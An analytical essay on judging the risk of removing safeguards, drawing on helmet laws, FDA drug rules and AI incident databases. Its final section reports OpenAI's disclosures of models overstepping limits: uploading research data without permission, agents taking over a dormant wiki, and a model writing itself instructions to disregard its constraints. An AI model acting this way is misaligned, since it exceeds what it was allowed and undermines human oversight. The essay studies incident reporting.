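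The 7% could be too low or too high. The national figure includes other states that had repealed their laws, and registrations are a poor measure of riding. The average American motorcycle covered 28% fewer miles in 2002 than in 1998, and nobody knows whether mileage also fell in Florida. On the other hand, deaths in Florida began to climb in the first half of 2000, before the repeal took effect.

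Ulmer and Northrup also compared monthly deaths with those in neighbouring Georgia, which kept its law. They estimate that the repeal added 9.1 deaths a month, or 109 a year. That is more than the total increase, from 181 deaths a year in the 30 months before the repeal to 280 in the 30 months after it. Registrations rose by a third, so the estimate probably exceeds the number of deaths caused by riding without helmets. However, some of the new riders may have taken up motorcycling because of the repeal, and a legislator might reasonably count their deaths among its effects.

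Michigan partly repealed its motorcycle helmet law in April 2012. *The Impact of Michigan’s Partial Repeal of the Universal Motorcycle Helmet Law* (Carter, Buckley and colleagues, 2017) measured deaths as a share of riders in police-reported crashes. Helmet use among these riders fell from 93% to 71% after the repeal, but the share who died hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.2%. Among riders in hospital, the share with head injuries rose from 43.4% to 49.6%.

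The unchanged death rate is weak evidence that the repeal caused no deaths. Among riders in crashes, 5.4% of those without helmets died, compared with 2.8% of those with them. If helmets caused that whole difference, a 22-point rise in the share of riders without them should have raised the death rate by about 0.6 percentage points. With around 3,600 riders in crashes each year, chance alone could move the rate by about 0.8 points in either direction, so the study was too small to detect a 0.6-point increase.

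Helmet use also fell furthest among drunk riders, from 84% to 45%. The helmeted group then included fewer of the riders most likely to die, which may explain why its death rate dropped from 3.2% to 2.2%.

A later study compared Michigan with four other states and linked the repeal to an extra $5,785 in hospital costs per crash patient, according to the University of Michigan's *Motorcycle helmet repeal linked to 26% rise in crash-related hospital costs*. Like the death rate, this figure covers only people who crashed, so it can't show whether the repeal changed the number of crashes.

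### The limits of an incident-free record

The rule of three shows how long a clean record has to be:

| Risk to rule out | Removals needed without an incident |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A single incident raises the last number to about 4.7 million. An organisation that removes 1,000 approval steps a year would need 3,000 years to show that the risk is below one in a million, even with no incidents.

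A trial long enough to rule out a given risk will cause three incidents on average if the risk is that high. Such a trial may be acceptable when the incident is a pneumonia that doctors can treat, but nobody should run one when the incident is the loss of an aircraft. In that case, the decision about the safeguard has to rest on other evidence or on the argument for precaution.

The rule also assumes that the removals are independent. Suppose 30 companies each remove 100 approval steps, and nothing goes wrong. If all 3,000 removals are independent, the limit is 0.1%. But if each company runs all its steps on the same software, so that either all of them would fail or none would, there are effectively only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%. The truth is usually somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from an incident-free record, because it contains no failures from which to judge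 how often they occur together.

Conditions can change after the record ends. The Spanish trial followed the previously ill patients for a median of 12 months, so its 65 person-years of data can't show what happens in the tenth year without the drug. HIV treatment can stop working in that time. In the European study, among patients off the drug with a CD4 count above 200, recurrences were about seven times as frequent in those with a lot of virus in their blood as in those with little. Similarly, if a company changes its software after removing an approver, its clean record covers only the old version.

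Finally, a record may show no incidents because nobody looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that a crime survey with no reported burglaries is much better evidence that none occurred if 99% of the population answered than if 10% did.

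The formula can account for underreporting if the reporting rate is known. When only a share *r* of incidents is recorded, the limit becomes 3/(*r* × *n*). With 3,000 removals and the 35% of incidents that American hospitals may capture, the limit is 0.29% instead of 0.1%. If the reporting rate is unknown and could be close to zero, a record with no incidents sets no upper limit on the incident rate.

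### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents and may help us learn about risks too rare to measure directly, but they too can go unreported. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) studied a Dutch chemical plant whose staff filed about two reports a day and did not fear punishment for doing so. The researchers asked 21 operators to keep a diary for 15 working days, recording every mistake of their own that they caught and corrected. The operators recorded 33 and said they would have reported only three to the plant's near-miss system.

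They thought a mistake wasn't worth reporting if it had no consequences or if they had fully corrected it, and none of them mentioned fear or shame. Yet they judged that these mistakes could have done as much damage as the incidents people normally reported. Because staff left out the cases that had ended best, the near-miss system was also selecting on the outcome.

When no accidents have occurred, even a complete count of near misses does not by itself lower the upper limit on accident risk. Suppose 100,000 removals produce 20 near misses and no accidents. The accident risk is the chance of a near miss, 20 in 100,000, multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes an accident. Nobody knows the second number. Twenty near misses without an accident show only that it is below about 3/20, or 15%. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same limit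 without the near misses, because their number cancels out in the multiplication.

Near misses improve the estimate only if the share that would end in an accident is measured separately, such as in a simulator or a bench test. If tests showed that this share was at most 1%, the limit would fall to about 2 in a million, ignoring uncertainty in the near-miss count. The limit would also cover only accidents that begin with that kind of near miss.

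Comparing near misses before and after removing a safeguard can give the wrong answer. A bad request that an approver stops is a near miss. Without the approver, the same request may go through and become an accident, so near misses could fall while accidents rise.

Near misses are probably most useful before anyone removes the safeguard. If an approver reviewed 10,000 requests and blocked 12 that would have done harm, removing the approver would add about 12 incidents per 10,000 requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 21. This estimate requires no trial, so it exposes nobody to the harm. It assumes that no other check would have stopped the 12, that somebody can tell which blocked requests were really harmful, and that people would keep making the same requests once nobody was checking them. It also works only for safeguards whose interventions are recorded, such as an approver's refusals.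 Nobody records the crashes that a warning sign prevents by getting drivers to slow down.

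## Two drug-safety rules relaxed on different evidence

Regulators often remove a safeguard without a randomised withdrawal trial. The FDA can attach conditions to a risky drug, such as limits on who may prescribe it or where patients may collect it. By October 2023 it had ended ten programmes of these conditions. According to a group of scholars of food and drug law, none of the FDA's public memoranda on those ten programmes cited a controlled study comparing the drug's safety with and without the conditions.

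The agency therefore relies on other evidence, which varies in strength. For clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, it had studies of treated patients, including those who were not harmed. For mifepristone, a drug that ends pregnancies, it relied partly on voluntary reports, having ended a reporting requirement five years earlier.

### Clozapine and the compulsory blood test

Clozapine treats people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. A blood test can reveal the shortage early enough for doctors to intervene. The FDA required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enrol in a programme, and pharmacists could dispense the drug only if the patient's blood counts had been reported to it. The FDA ended these requirements on June 13, 2025.

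The FDA (2025) says it examined whether the risk had changed since the drug's approval in 1989, whether health professionals now understood the risk better, and to what extent they tested their patients. The agency read the published literature and its own adverse-event reports. It also ran studies with Brigham and Women's Hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and its Sentinel system, which draws on data from health networks and insurers. Together the studies covered 20 years and several types of health care and insurance.

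The studies could supply the denominator that the adverse-event reports lacked, because hospital systems and insurers record every patient who gets clozapine through them.

The FDA concluded that the risk is greatest in the first several months and never reaches zero. But its notice gives no rates, so readers can't use it to calculate the excess risk from ending the programme.

Even an exact rate of neutropenia would not be enough for that. The drug causes the neutropenia, and the programme could reduce the harm only by getting more patients tested. As a rough approximation:

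Excess risk = (fall in the share of patients tested) × (extra risk to a patient who goes untested)

Suppose 95% of patients were tested under the programme, 85% are tested without it, and going untested adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fatal infection. The excess risk is then 0.10 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. It would be higher if the patients who stop being tested are mostly new patients, who are at the greatest risk.

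Testing rates from years when a pharmacist could refuse to dispense the drug don't show what doctors will do once nobody checks. The FDA found that prescribers appear to understand the risk more broadly than in 1989 and that training and guidelines have improved. These changes make it more likely that doctors will keep testing, but that is still a prediction.

The FDA stopped enforcing blood tests but still recommends them at the frequencies in the prescribing information, and the drug still has a boxed warning about neutropenia. Most of the agency's outside advisers agreed in November 2024 that doctors should keep testing but no longer needed to document it through the programme.

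The programme also had drawbacks that would not appear in a file of neutropenia cases. Patients and caregivers told the advisers that it sometimes kept people from getting clozapine. One approved use of the drug is treating people with schizophrenia who have been suicidal, so going without it may also be dangerous.

Ending the programme also ended its collection of patients' blood counts from doctors. Doctors find neutropenia mainly by testing for it. If 100 patients develop it and the share tested falls from 95% to 85%, recorded cases will fall from 95 to 85 even though the true number hasn't changed. Hospital admissions and deaths from infection would be a better measure, because doctors record them whether or not the patient's blood was tested. The FDA can look for them in the health systems it has already studied, using the same denominator.

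### Mifepristone and the duty to report

The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, for use with a second drug, misoprostol. Patients had to collect mifepristone in person from their health care provider. Prescribers had to report any hospitalisation, blood transfusion or other serious event to the manufacturer, Danco.

In 2016 the agency cut this duty back to deaths. In the same decision it extended the drug's use from 49 to 70 days of pregnancy, let some non-physicians prescribe it and reduced the required visits from three to one. The rule on collecting the drug in person lasted longer, but with interruptions. The lawyer Unikowsky (2026), in *Rationality is not irrational*, gives the dates:

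| Period | What prescribers had to report | Collection in person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 to 2016 | Deaths and other serious events | Required |
| 2016 to July 2020 | Deaths | Required |
| July 2020 to January 2021 | Deaths | Not required, because of a court order |
| January to April 2021 | Deaths | Required |
| From April 2021 | Deaths | Not enforced, and formally dropped in January 2023 |

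Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued. In August 2023, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the 2016 and 2021 decisions were probably unlawful (Judge Elrod, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, 2023). The FDA had justified ending the reports in 2016 by saying that 15 years of them had made the risks well known. The court objected that those reports came from use under the old conditions, which the FDA was loosening in the same decision.

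The court objected more sharply to the 2021 decision, in which the FDA had cited the adverse-event reports as evidence that patients did not need to collect the drug in person. Quoting an earlier ruling in the case, the court held that an agency can't end a reporting requirement and then "use the resulting absence of data to support its decision".

The reports from the months without the rule described five events, three of them deaths. A report does not establish that the drug caused the event. Hospital admissions normally outnumber deaths, so the reports probably omit many admissions, as one would expect when prescribers have to report only deaths.

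Elrod also cited a doctor's testimony that one provider, Planned Parenthood, had reported 1,530 adverse events for 2010, while the FDA's database held 664 from all providers nationwide. If both counts used the same definition of an adverse event, the database held at most 43% of the events, but the definitions may have differed, since prescribers had to report only serious events. Because that duty was still in force in 2010, the comparison can't show what the 2016 change did. If anything, it weakens the evidence from the 15 years of reports on which the FDA relied.

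### What the FDA and its defenders replied

The Justice Department (2023), which represented the FDA, answered that the drug's safety profile had remained "essentially unchanged" over 15 years of heightened reporting. In its later brief to the Supreme Court, the department put the number of uses in those years at more than 2.5 million. Danco counted 878 reported hospitalisations among them, or 3.5 per 10,000. If only 43% of hospitalisations were reported, the true rate would be about 8 per 10,000. Both rates measure the risk before the rules changed, so they can't show what happened afterwards.

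The agency could draw on published studies with known numbers of patients for the changes themselves. The Justice Department cited a review of 20 studies with more than 30,000 women that supported the new dosing up to 70 days, and studies of almost 2,400 people that supported follow-up outside the clinic. The 2016 reporting change did not affect these studies because they enrolled patients before their outcomes were known, or at least counted every patient.

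The studies of sending the drug by mail were weaker. Elrod reports that the FDA noted that some were small or lost track of patients, and that few tested the method of dispensing separately from remote consultations. The FDA concluded that the studies alone could not establish that mail dispensing was safe. Some studies suggested that patients who got the drug by mail visited emergency rooms or urgent care more often. According to the Justice Department, half of those visits in one study involved no medical treatment, and the FDA saw no matching rise in serious events.

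Serious events are too rare for a small study to detect a difference in how often they occur. If 3.5 patients in 10,000 are admitted to hospital, a study would need about 67,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A study of a few hundred patients would usually see no admissions in either group.

The Justice Department also argued that the FDA had never used the voluntary reports to calculate rates, only to look for new safety concerns, and that it relies on the same kind of reports for nearly all drugs. Looking for unexpected kinds of harm is a sound use of failure records. But the FDA had also concluded that adverse events did not appear to differ between the months with and without in-person collection. That conclusion implicitly compares rates, so it holds only if the number of patients and the share of events reported were similar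 in both periods.

Another reply was that reporting had not stopped, because prescribers still had to report deaths and the manufacturer had its own reporting duties. Kessler, Henney and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Former U.S. Food and Drug Administration Commissioners and Acting Commissioners*, explain that drug companies must report serious and unexpected events within 15 days and file further reports every quarter. Unikowsky adds that when the FDA relaxed the prescribers' duty in 2016, it expected to learn of the other serious events from the manufacturer's regular reports.

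However, a manufacturer can report only the events it learns about. Elrod points out that Danco has no direct contact with patients and that prescribers no longer had to tell it about non-fatal events. Danco's records for the period contained the same cases as the FDA's database, but this doesn't mean that no events were missing, because Danco has to forward its cases to the FDA.

The food-and-drug-law scholars argued more broadly that no drug has complete reporting, so if the FDA needed complete reports before relaxing a rule, it could never relax one. They also stressed that the law requires the agency to weigh a rule's burden on patients and the health system, and does not require a clinical trial before changing a rule. They seem right that complete data can't be a precondition, but weak counts are still weak evidence even when an agency may lawfully act on them.

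### Which comparison the lost reports spoil

The court's objection applies fully to any comparison of the years before and after 2016. A fall in reports of non-fatal events after that year could mean that there were fewer events or that fewer people reported them. The other changes in the same decision make these two explanations even harder to tell apart.

The objection is weaker against the FDA's 2021 comparison. According to Danco, the agency compared nearly nine months when it enforced in-person collection with eleven months when it did not. Both periods came after 2016, so prescribers had the same reporting duties in each, and a low reporting rate would not by itself distort the comparison.

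Five reports are also too few for that comparison to show much. A count of five is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7 reports over such a period, so even a doubling of the risk might have gone unnoticed. The reporting rate may also have changed without any change in the rules. A prescriber who never meets the patient is perhaps less likely to hear that she went to hospital, and the pandemic changed how people used hospitals. The lack of a visible difference was therefore weak evidence either that dropping the rule was safe or that it was dangerous.

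The clozapine review had better evidence on this point because its studies counted patients in health systems that keep records for their own purposes. The 2021 mifepristone decision also drew on studies with denominators, but the FDA said those studies were not enough on their own to support the decision.

### Where the litigation stands

The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in 2024 because the doctors lacked standing, meaning the FDA's decisions had not injured them in a way that entitled them to sue. The Court did not decide whether the agency could rely on the reports.

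Louisiana, which bans most abortions, brought a new case in October 2025. It argued that the FDA had relied on flawed or nonexistent data, according to Straight Arrow News' *Appeals court blocks dispensing of abortion drug mifepristone by mail, telehealth*. On May 1, 2026, the Fifth Circuit temporarily restored the requirement to collect mifepristone in person nationwide (Sneed, 2026, *Appeals court blocks FDA rule that allows women to obtain abortion drugs*). Unikowsky, who thinks the order was wrong, notes that it relied heavily on the reversed 2023 opinion. The Supreme Court then blocked the order.

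In September a Fifth Circuit panel questioned whether Louisiana has standing, so this case too could end without a ruling on the evidence. CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year* (2026) reported in October that the Supreme Court's block would keep the current rules in place even if the panel ruled for the state.

The FDA expects results from a new safety study in December 2026 and a report by March 2027. The study covers 100,000 women, according to Baptist Press' *FDA delays abortion pill safety study results, retaining telehealth prescriptions* (2026). If half of them received the drug by mail and half in person, and 3.5 in 10,000 of the safer group went to hospital, the study would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting a doubled rate in the other group. The chance would be higher if hospital admissions are more common than the old reports suggest.

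The agency is also searching Sentinel data for unknown safety problems. But if a patient pays for the drug herself and doesn't mention it at the hospital, insurance records would count her neither among the incidents nor among the people who took the drug.

### When a reporting rule goes along with the safeguard

Counts before and after a withdrawal differ for three reasons, which multiply:

Reports after / reports before = (ratio of risks) × (ratio of exposures) × (ratio of reporting rates)

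Suppose 100,000 people a year take a drug, and 100 of them have a serious event. Doctors must report these events, and 60 reports arrive. The regulator then drops a safeguard and the duty to report together. The risk doubles, so 200 people have an event, but the reporting rate falls from 60% to 20%, and only 40 reports arrive. The count has fallen by a third while the harm has doubled:

40 / 60 = 2 × 1 × (20% / 60%)

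If the number of users stays the same, the number of reported events falls whenever the reporting rate drops by a larger factor than the risk rises. Conversely, if removing a safeguard attracts publicity, people may report more events than before, which would make a harmless change look dangerous.

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to keep the reporting rule for a fixed period after removing the safeguard. Someone still has to count the users, and publicity could affect how many events people report, but the regulator will not have changed the reporting rate by ending the rule. Alternatively, the regulator could end the reporting rule first and keep the safeguard for another year. If the risk and the number of users stay the same, the fall in reports during that year measures the fall in the reporting rate, and the regulator can allow for it when it later removes the safeguard.

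Neither remedy helps once both rules are gone. Researchers can then compare only events that people still have to report, such as deaths from mifepristone, but these may be too rare to reveal a moderate change. Otherwise they need records kept for another reason, such as hospital admissions, and a count of everyone who took the drug.

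## What AI incident databases record and leave out

After the FDA cut back its reports on mifepristone, researchers could still use hospital and insurance records, which include patients who came to no harm. People studying what happens when a company removes a safeguard from an AI system seldom have such records and rely mostly on public incident databases built from news stories. These databases by definition exclude removals that led to no incident, and they also miss many failures.

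### How a case gets in

The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules that the database's editors follow. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors check that the source describes a specific event, identifies an AI system, and gives adequate evidence of harm or near harm. They also apply a but-for test by considering whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.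 They normally reject forecasts, general criticism of a product, and errors confined to tests or private drafts. They do not try to determine whether every allegation is true.

An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It counts if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because that safeguard is part of the system. The database therefore leaves out many occasions when a safeguard worked, as well as those when none was needed.

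Suppose a company uses AI software to pay invoices, and a person has to approve each payment. The rules would probably treat the possible outcomes like this:

| Approval step | What happens | In the database? | Cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | Every payment is correct | No | *b* |
| Removed | The software pays a fraudster | Yes, if somebody reports it publicly | *a* |
| Removed | The software tries to pay a fraudster, but a bank employee stops the transfer | Yes, as a near harm, if somebody reports it publicly | *a* |
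| Kept | The approver refuses to pay a fraudster | Probably not, because the approver is part of the system | *d* |
| Kept | The approver lets a payment to a fraudster through | Yes, if somebody reports it publicly | *c* |

The one other way an uneventful withdrawal can enter the database is through a separate list of "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced this list in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. If a newspaper warned that dropping the approval step would invite fraud, an editor might file the story there. One of the paper's examples is a report that China had developed an AI "prosecutor", which wasn't an incident because the "inevitable harm event" had not happened yet. Because the list contains only cases that somebody already considers dangerous, it is not a sample of withdrawals and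 would not supply cell *b*.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of the contributors who described their habits submit articles they happen to read. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what about a hundred people see in the news. By the database's own account, its editors' rules also grow over time, so the number of recorded incidents can change because the criteria changed.

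The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service groups articles about the same happening into "events" and passes on those that mention AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident led to harm, and a hazard could plausibly lead to harm.
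3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. A language model checks whether the event matches one that is already in the monitor.

The models that classify news stories identify between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day, based on two figures the OECD gives. A company that removed a safeguard without consequences would rarely make the news, and if it did, the models should classify the story as unrelated unless it described a plausible danger.

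The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or analysis that appears months later is likely to become a separate entry. This can greatly inflate the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

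The AI Incident Database can err the other way, because one entry may cover many people. The same search found 12 entries for 2025, which a language model estimated to cover between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations. Two entries accounted for nearly all of those conversations, and one of the two was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Dividing the number of entries by a measure of use therefore requires first checking what each entry represents.

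### Fields for a missing safeguard

Researchers studying the withdrawal of safeguards also need to know whether the safeguard was in place at the time of each recorded failure. The AI Incident Database's four core fields cover the developer, the organisation or person who used the system, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but not safeguards. The short description, usually about 500 characters, may mention a missing check if the news story did. Editors can also record responses to an incident, including new review controls, so a safeguard added after an incident may be easier to find than one removed before it.

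Volunteers can add technical causes from an optional list, described in the AI Incident Database's *GMF*. The most common labels for known failures include "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, and "Unsafe Exposure or Access", with 47. The second label might cover some systems that lacked a safeguard, but it does not show whether someone removed the safeguard or it never existed. A second optional scheme has 70 fields, so some entries may contain more detail than the core fields require.

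The OECD's proposed common form for reporting AI incidents has 29 questions, seven of them mandatory (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). None is about missing safeguards. The closest is an optional question about the system's autonomy, with answers ranging from only supporting a human to acting with the human out of the loop. This would identify incidents in which nobody was approving the system's actions, but it wouldn't show whether anybody had done so in the past.

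If a survey showed how common systems with the human out of the loop are, a researcher could still use the answers to estimate a risk ratio, by comparing that share with such systems' share of incidents. Another optional question covers how widely the system was in use, from a pilot project to several sectors or countries. This is the form's only indication of exposure, and a system in "widespread" use could have made a thousand decisions or a billion.

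### Six filters between a harm and the database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Suppose an insurer stops having staff review the claims that its software rejects, and the software starts rejecting valid ones:

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. A customer sees the rejection but may assume it was correct.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure. The letter may not mention that software made the decision.
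3. **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive. The insurer may keep the claim but not the software's reasons for rejecting it.
4. **Disclosure and reporting.** The record has to reach somebody who will report it. A customer who complains and gets paid will probably not call a journalist.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. A story in a small local newspaper may escape both volunteers and news services.
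6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition. An article which says only that rejections have increased may not describe a specific event.

A failure must be noticed before it can be recorded, and noticing it depends on the safeguard itself. The staff who reviewed rejections were the most likely to notice a wrong one, so removing them adds failures and makes each one harder to find.

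A harm must pass all six filters to be recorded, so the pass rates multiply. Suppose each filter passes 90% of dramatic harms but only half of quiet ones. Then 53% of dramatic harms reach the database, and fewer than 2% of quiet ones do. A database with 53 dramatic harms and 16 quiet ones could therefore mean that 100 dramatic harms and about 1,000 quiet ones occurred.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to pass the filters and reach an incident database are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, and they happen to well-resourced people who speak English and complain loudly. Their examples are an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a driverless car in a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Court cases over biased algorithms have a moderate chance. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources, such as a credit-scoring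 model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. This ranking seems plausible to me, but it is a judgement, and nobody has measured the share of harms that passes each filter.

AI companies are probably more likely to drop human review from routine decisions, such as small claims and credit checks, than from ones that could make headlines. If so, many of the failures that happen after they drop it will be the kind that databases rarely record.

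The missing successes lead AI incident databases to exaggerate the danger of removing safeguards, while the missing failures lead them to understate it. Both gaps are large, but nobody knows how large, so the direction of the overall error is unknown. Anyone who believes that the databases err in a particular direction needs evidence that the gap responsible matters more than the other.

### A test against California's driverless-car records

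For driverless cars, researchers can compare the news-based record with a much more complete one. California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total driverless miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the AI Incident Database against the collision reports. McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper.

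Researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on how many incidents it had and whether the number was rising. They did this separately for the driverless-car incidents in the database and for California's collision reports. The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months.

To judge that figure, we need to know how often the labels would agree by luck. This can be surprisingly often. If two inspectors each pass 90% of cars at random, they will agree on 82% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most by which it could:

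Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Abraham and colleagues put chance agreement at 9.7%, so

Kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Out of 85 months, the labels agreed in 13, when chance alone would have produced about 8. (The dates in the paper, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74 months, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

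Other comparisons also found little connection. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20. Abraham and colleagues looked for months when the typical level of each series changed. They found five such breaks in the collision reports and three in the database, and only two coincided. The database had no break in April 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing.

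Kappa is a somewhat harsh measure here, because 46 of the 85 months could not have matched. The database had no incidents in those months, so they were placed in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", but California had collisions in every month. Even if all the other months had matched, kappa would have been only about 0.4. Those 46 months still illustrate the problem, because a reader of the database would have seen no incidents while cars kept colliding.

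The two records also differ in what they include. California requires reports of minor collisions, while journalists mostly write about serious ones, so the database may track serious crashes better than collisions in general. The database's series also seems to include crashes in other states and crashes of human-supervised Teslas, which Abraham and colleagues exclude only later in their analysis.

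In that later part, they read the reports instead of relying on statistics. They identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, its competitor Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal from the market after an incident in October 2023. They conclude that a knowledgeable person can learn more from the database than a statistical model can. That is probably true, but this was an easy test because they already knew the history of driverless cars in California. They acknowledge that their reading found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous the cars were.

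Driverless car crashes should be relatively easy for a news-based database to capture, because they are sudden and clearly involve AI, and journalists follow the industry closely. If the database's counts don't track the actual number of these crashes, I would not expect them to track the number of wrongly rejected insurance claims.

### Why companies do not share their incidents

Companies could fill many of these gaps, since they know what their systems did and often why. When McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, he expected companies and governments to build and share their own collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and gives a legal explanation.

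The companies that understand AI failures best have a strong legal reason not to document them. To win damages in an American court, a person generally has to show harm. A company that records how its AI harmed people creates evidence of that harm, and a court can order the company to hand it over. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

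Many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records but don't use the word "harm". McGregor recommends that a company's lawyers turn its incidents into new requirements for its engineers. That might make products safer, but outsiders would still not see the incidents.

His explanation comes from years of talking to companies and governments rather than from a study, and embarrassment or the cost of keeping records could also explain the silence. Aviation offers some support for his view, since NASA's system protects pilots from some penalties and receives a great many reports.

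Fear of lawsuits could also discourage companies from recording the safeguards they removed without incident. If a company had listed 500 approval steps that it dropped without trouble, and the 501st removal harmed somebody, the list would show that the company knew it was running without a safeguard. A company might instead publish its successes and keep its failures private. The public record would then make removing safeguards look safer than it is, whereas a record of failures alone would make it look more dangerous.

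McGregor thinks governments face a related obstacle, because powerful companies will resist a government that collects evidence against them. He suggests that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, since they have shared that kind of information for decades.

### What the law requires companies to report

Some governments already require companies to report AI incidents. The table combines Mengesha and colleagues' summary of the AI laws with Abraham and colleagues' description of California's rules for driverless cars.

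| Law | Who reports | What they report | Measure of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide or use them | Serious incidents | None described |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Their developers | Serious incidents | None described |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | None described |
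| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | None described |
| California, driverless-car testing | Companies that test the cars | Collisions | Miles driven, every year |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so the first row does not apply yet. When it does, reports will go to national authorities, while reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish the two sets. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The California and New York laws on leading developers don't require incidents to be made public either. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents as such.

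Nothing in these summaries suggests that a company must report removing a safeguard if no incident follows. Under California law, a leading developer that removed a human check and then lost control of a model would have to report the loss of control, but if nothing happened, it would not have to report the removal as an incident.

The EU's rules on monitoring products after release come closer. They require companies to collect and analyse relevant data about high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, and that data could include how often people use them. But the rules do not specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could both comply and produce figures that aren't comparable.

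In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define terms such as "hazard", "failure" and "adverse event" for AI and create a path to federal incident reporting. Those definitions would determine what enters the record, but the bill would need a further requirement to provide a denominator, such as total use, for calculating incident rates. California's driverless-car rule shows that this is possible. Companies report their total miles, which include the uneventful ones, without having to describe each mile.

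### OpenAI's published cases

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of its own models misbehaving. It released six on September 16, and by mid-October it had disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

These reports include cases that would not usually qualify for the AI Incident Database. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains that the six in September came from training or evaluation, and that a case does not need to have caused harm to be reported. In one, a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. OpenAI also wants to publish examples of where safeguards "succeed or fail", according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting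 framework* (2026). Reports of successful safeguards would fill part of the gap left by the AI Incident Database's definition of near harm.

Every case still begins with something going wrong, and OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to findings that challenge assumptions. That is sensible for learning about new problems, but it means the number of reports can't reflect the number of incidents. If a model misbehaved in a new way once and in a familiar way 500 times, OpenAI might publish one report.

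This has apparently already affected what the public learns. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that the company knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

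OpenAI cautions that the September reports describe individual cases, do not show how often its models misbehave, and are not a complete list. To turn the six September cases into a rate, a reader would need to know how many runs the company examined and how it searched them. If it found every case, the rate would be 0.06% for 10,000 runs but 0.00006% for 10 million. In one report, OpenAI found 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions for itself, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. How alarming that number is also depends on how many summaries OpenAI examined.

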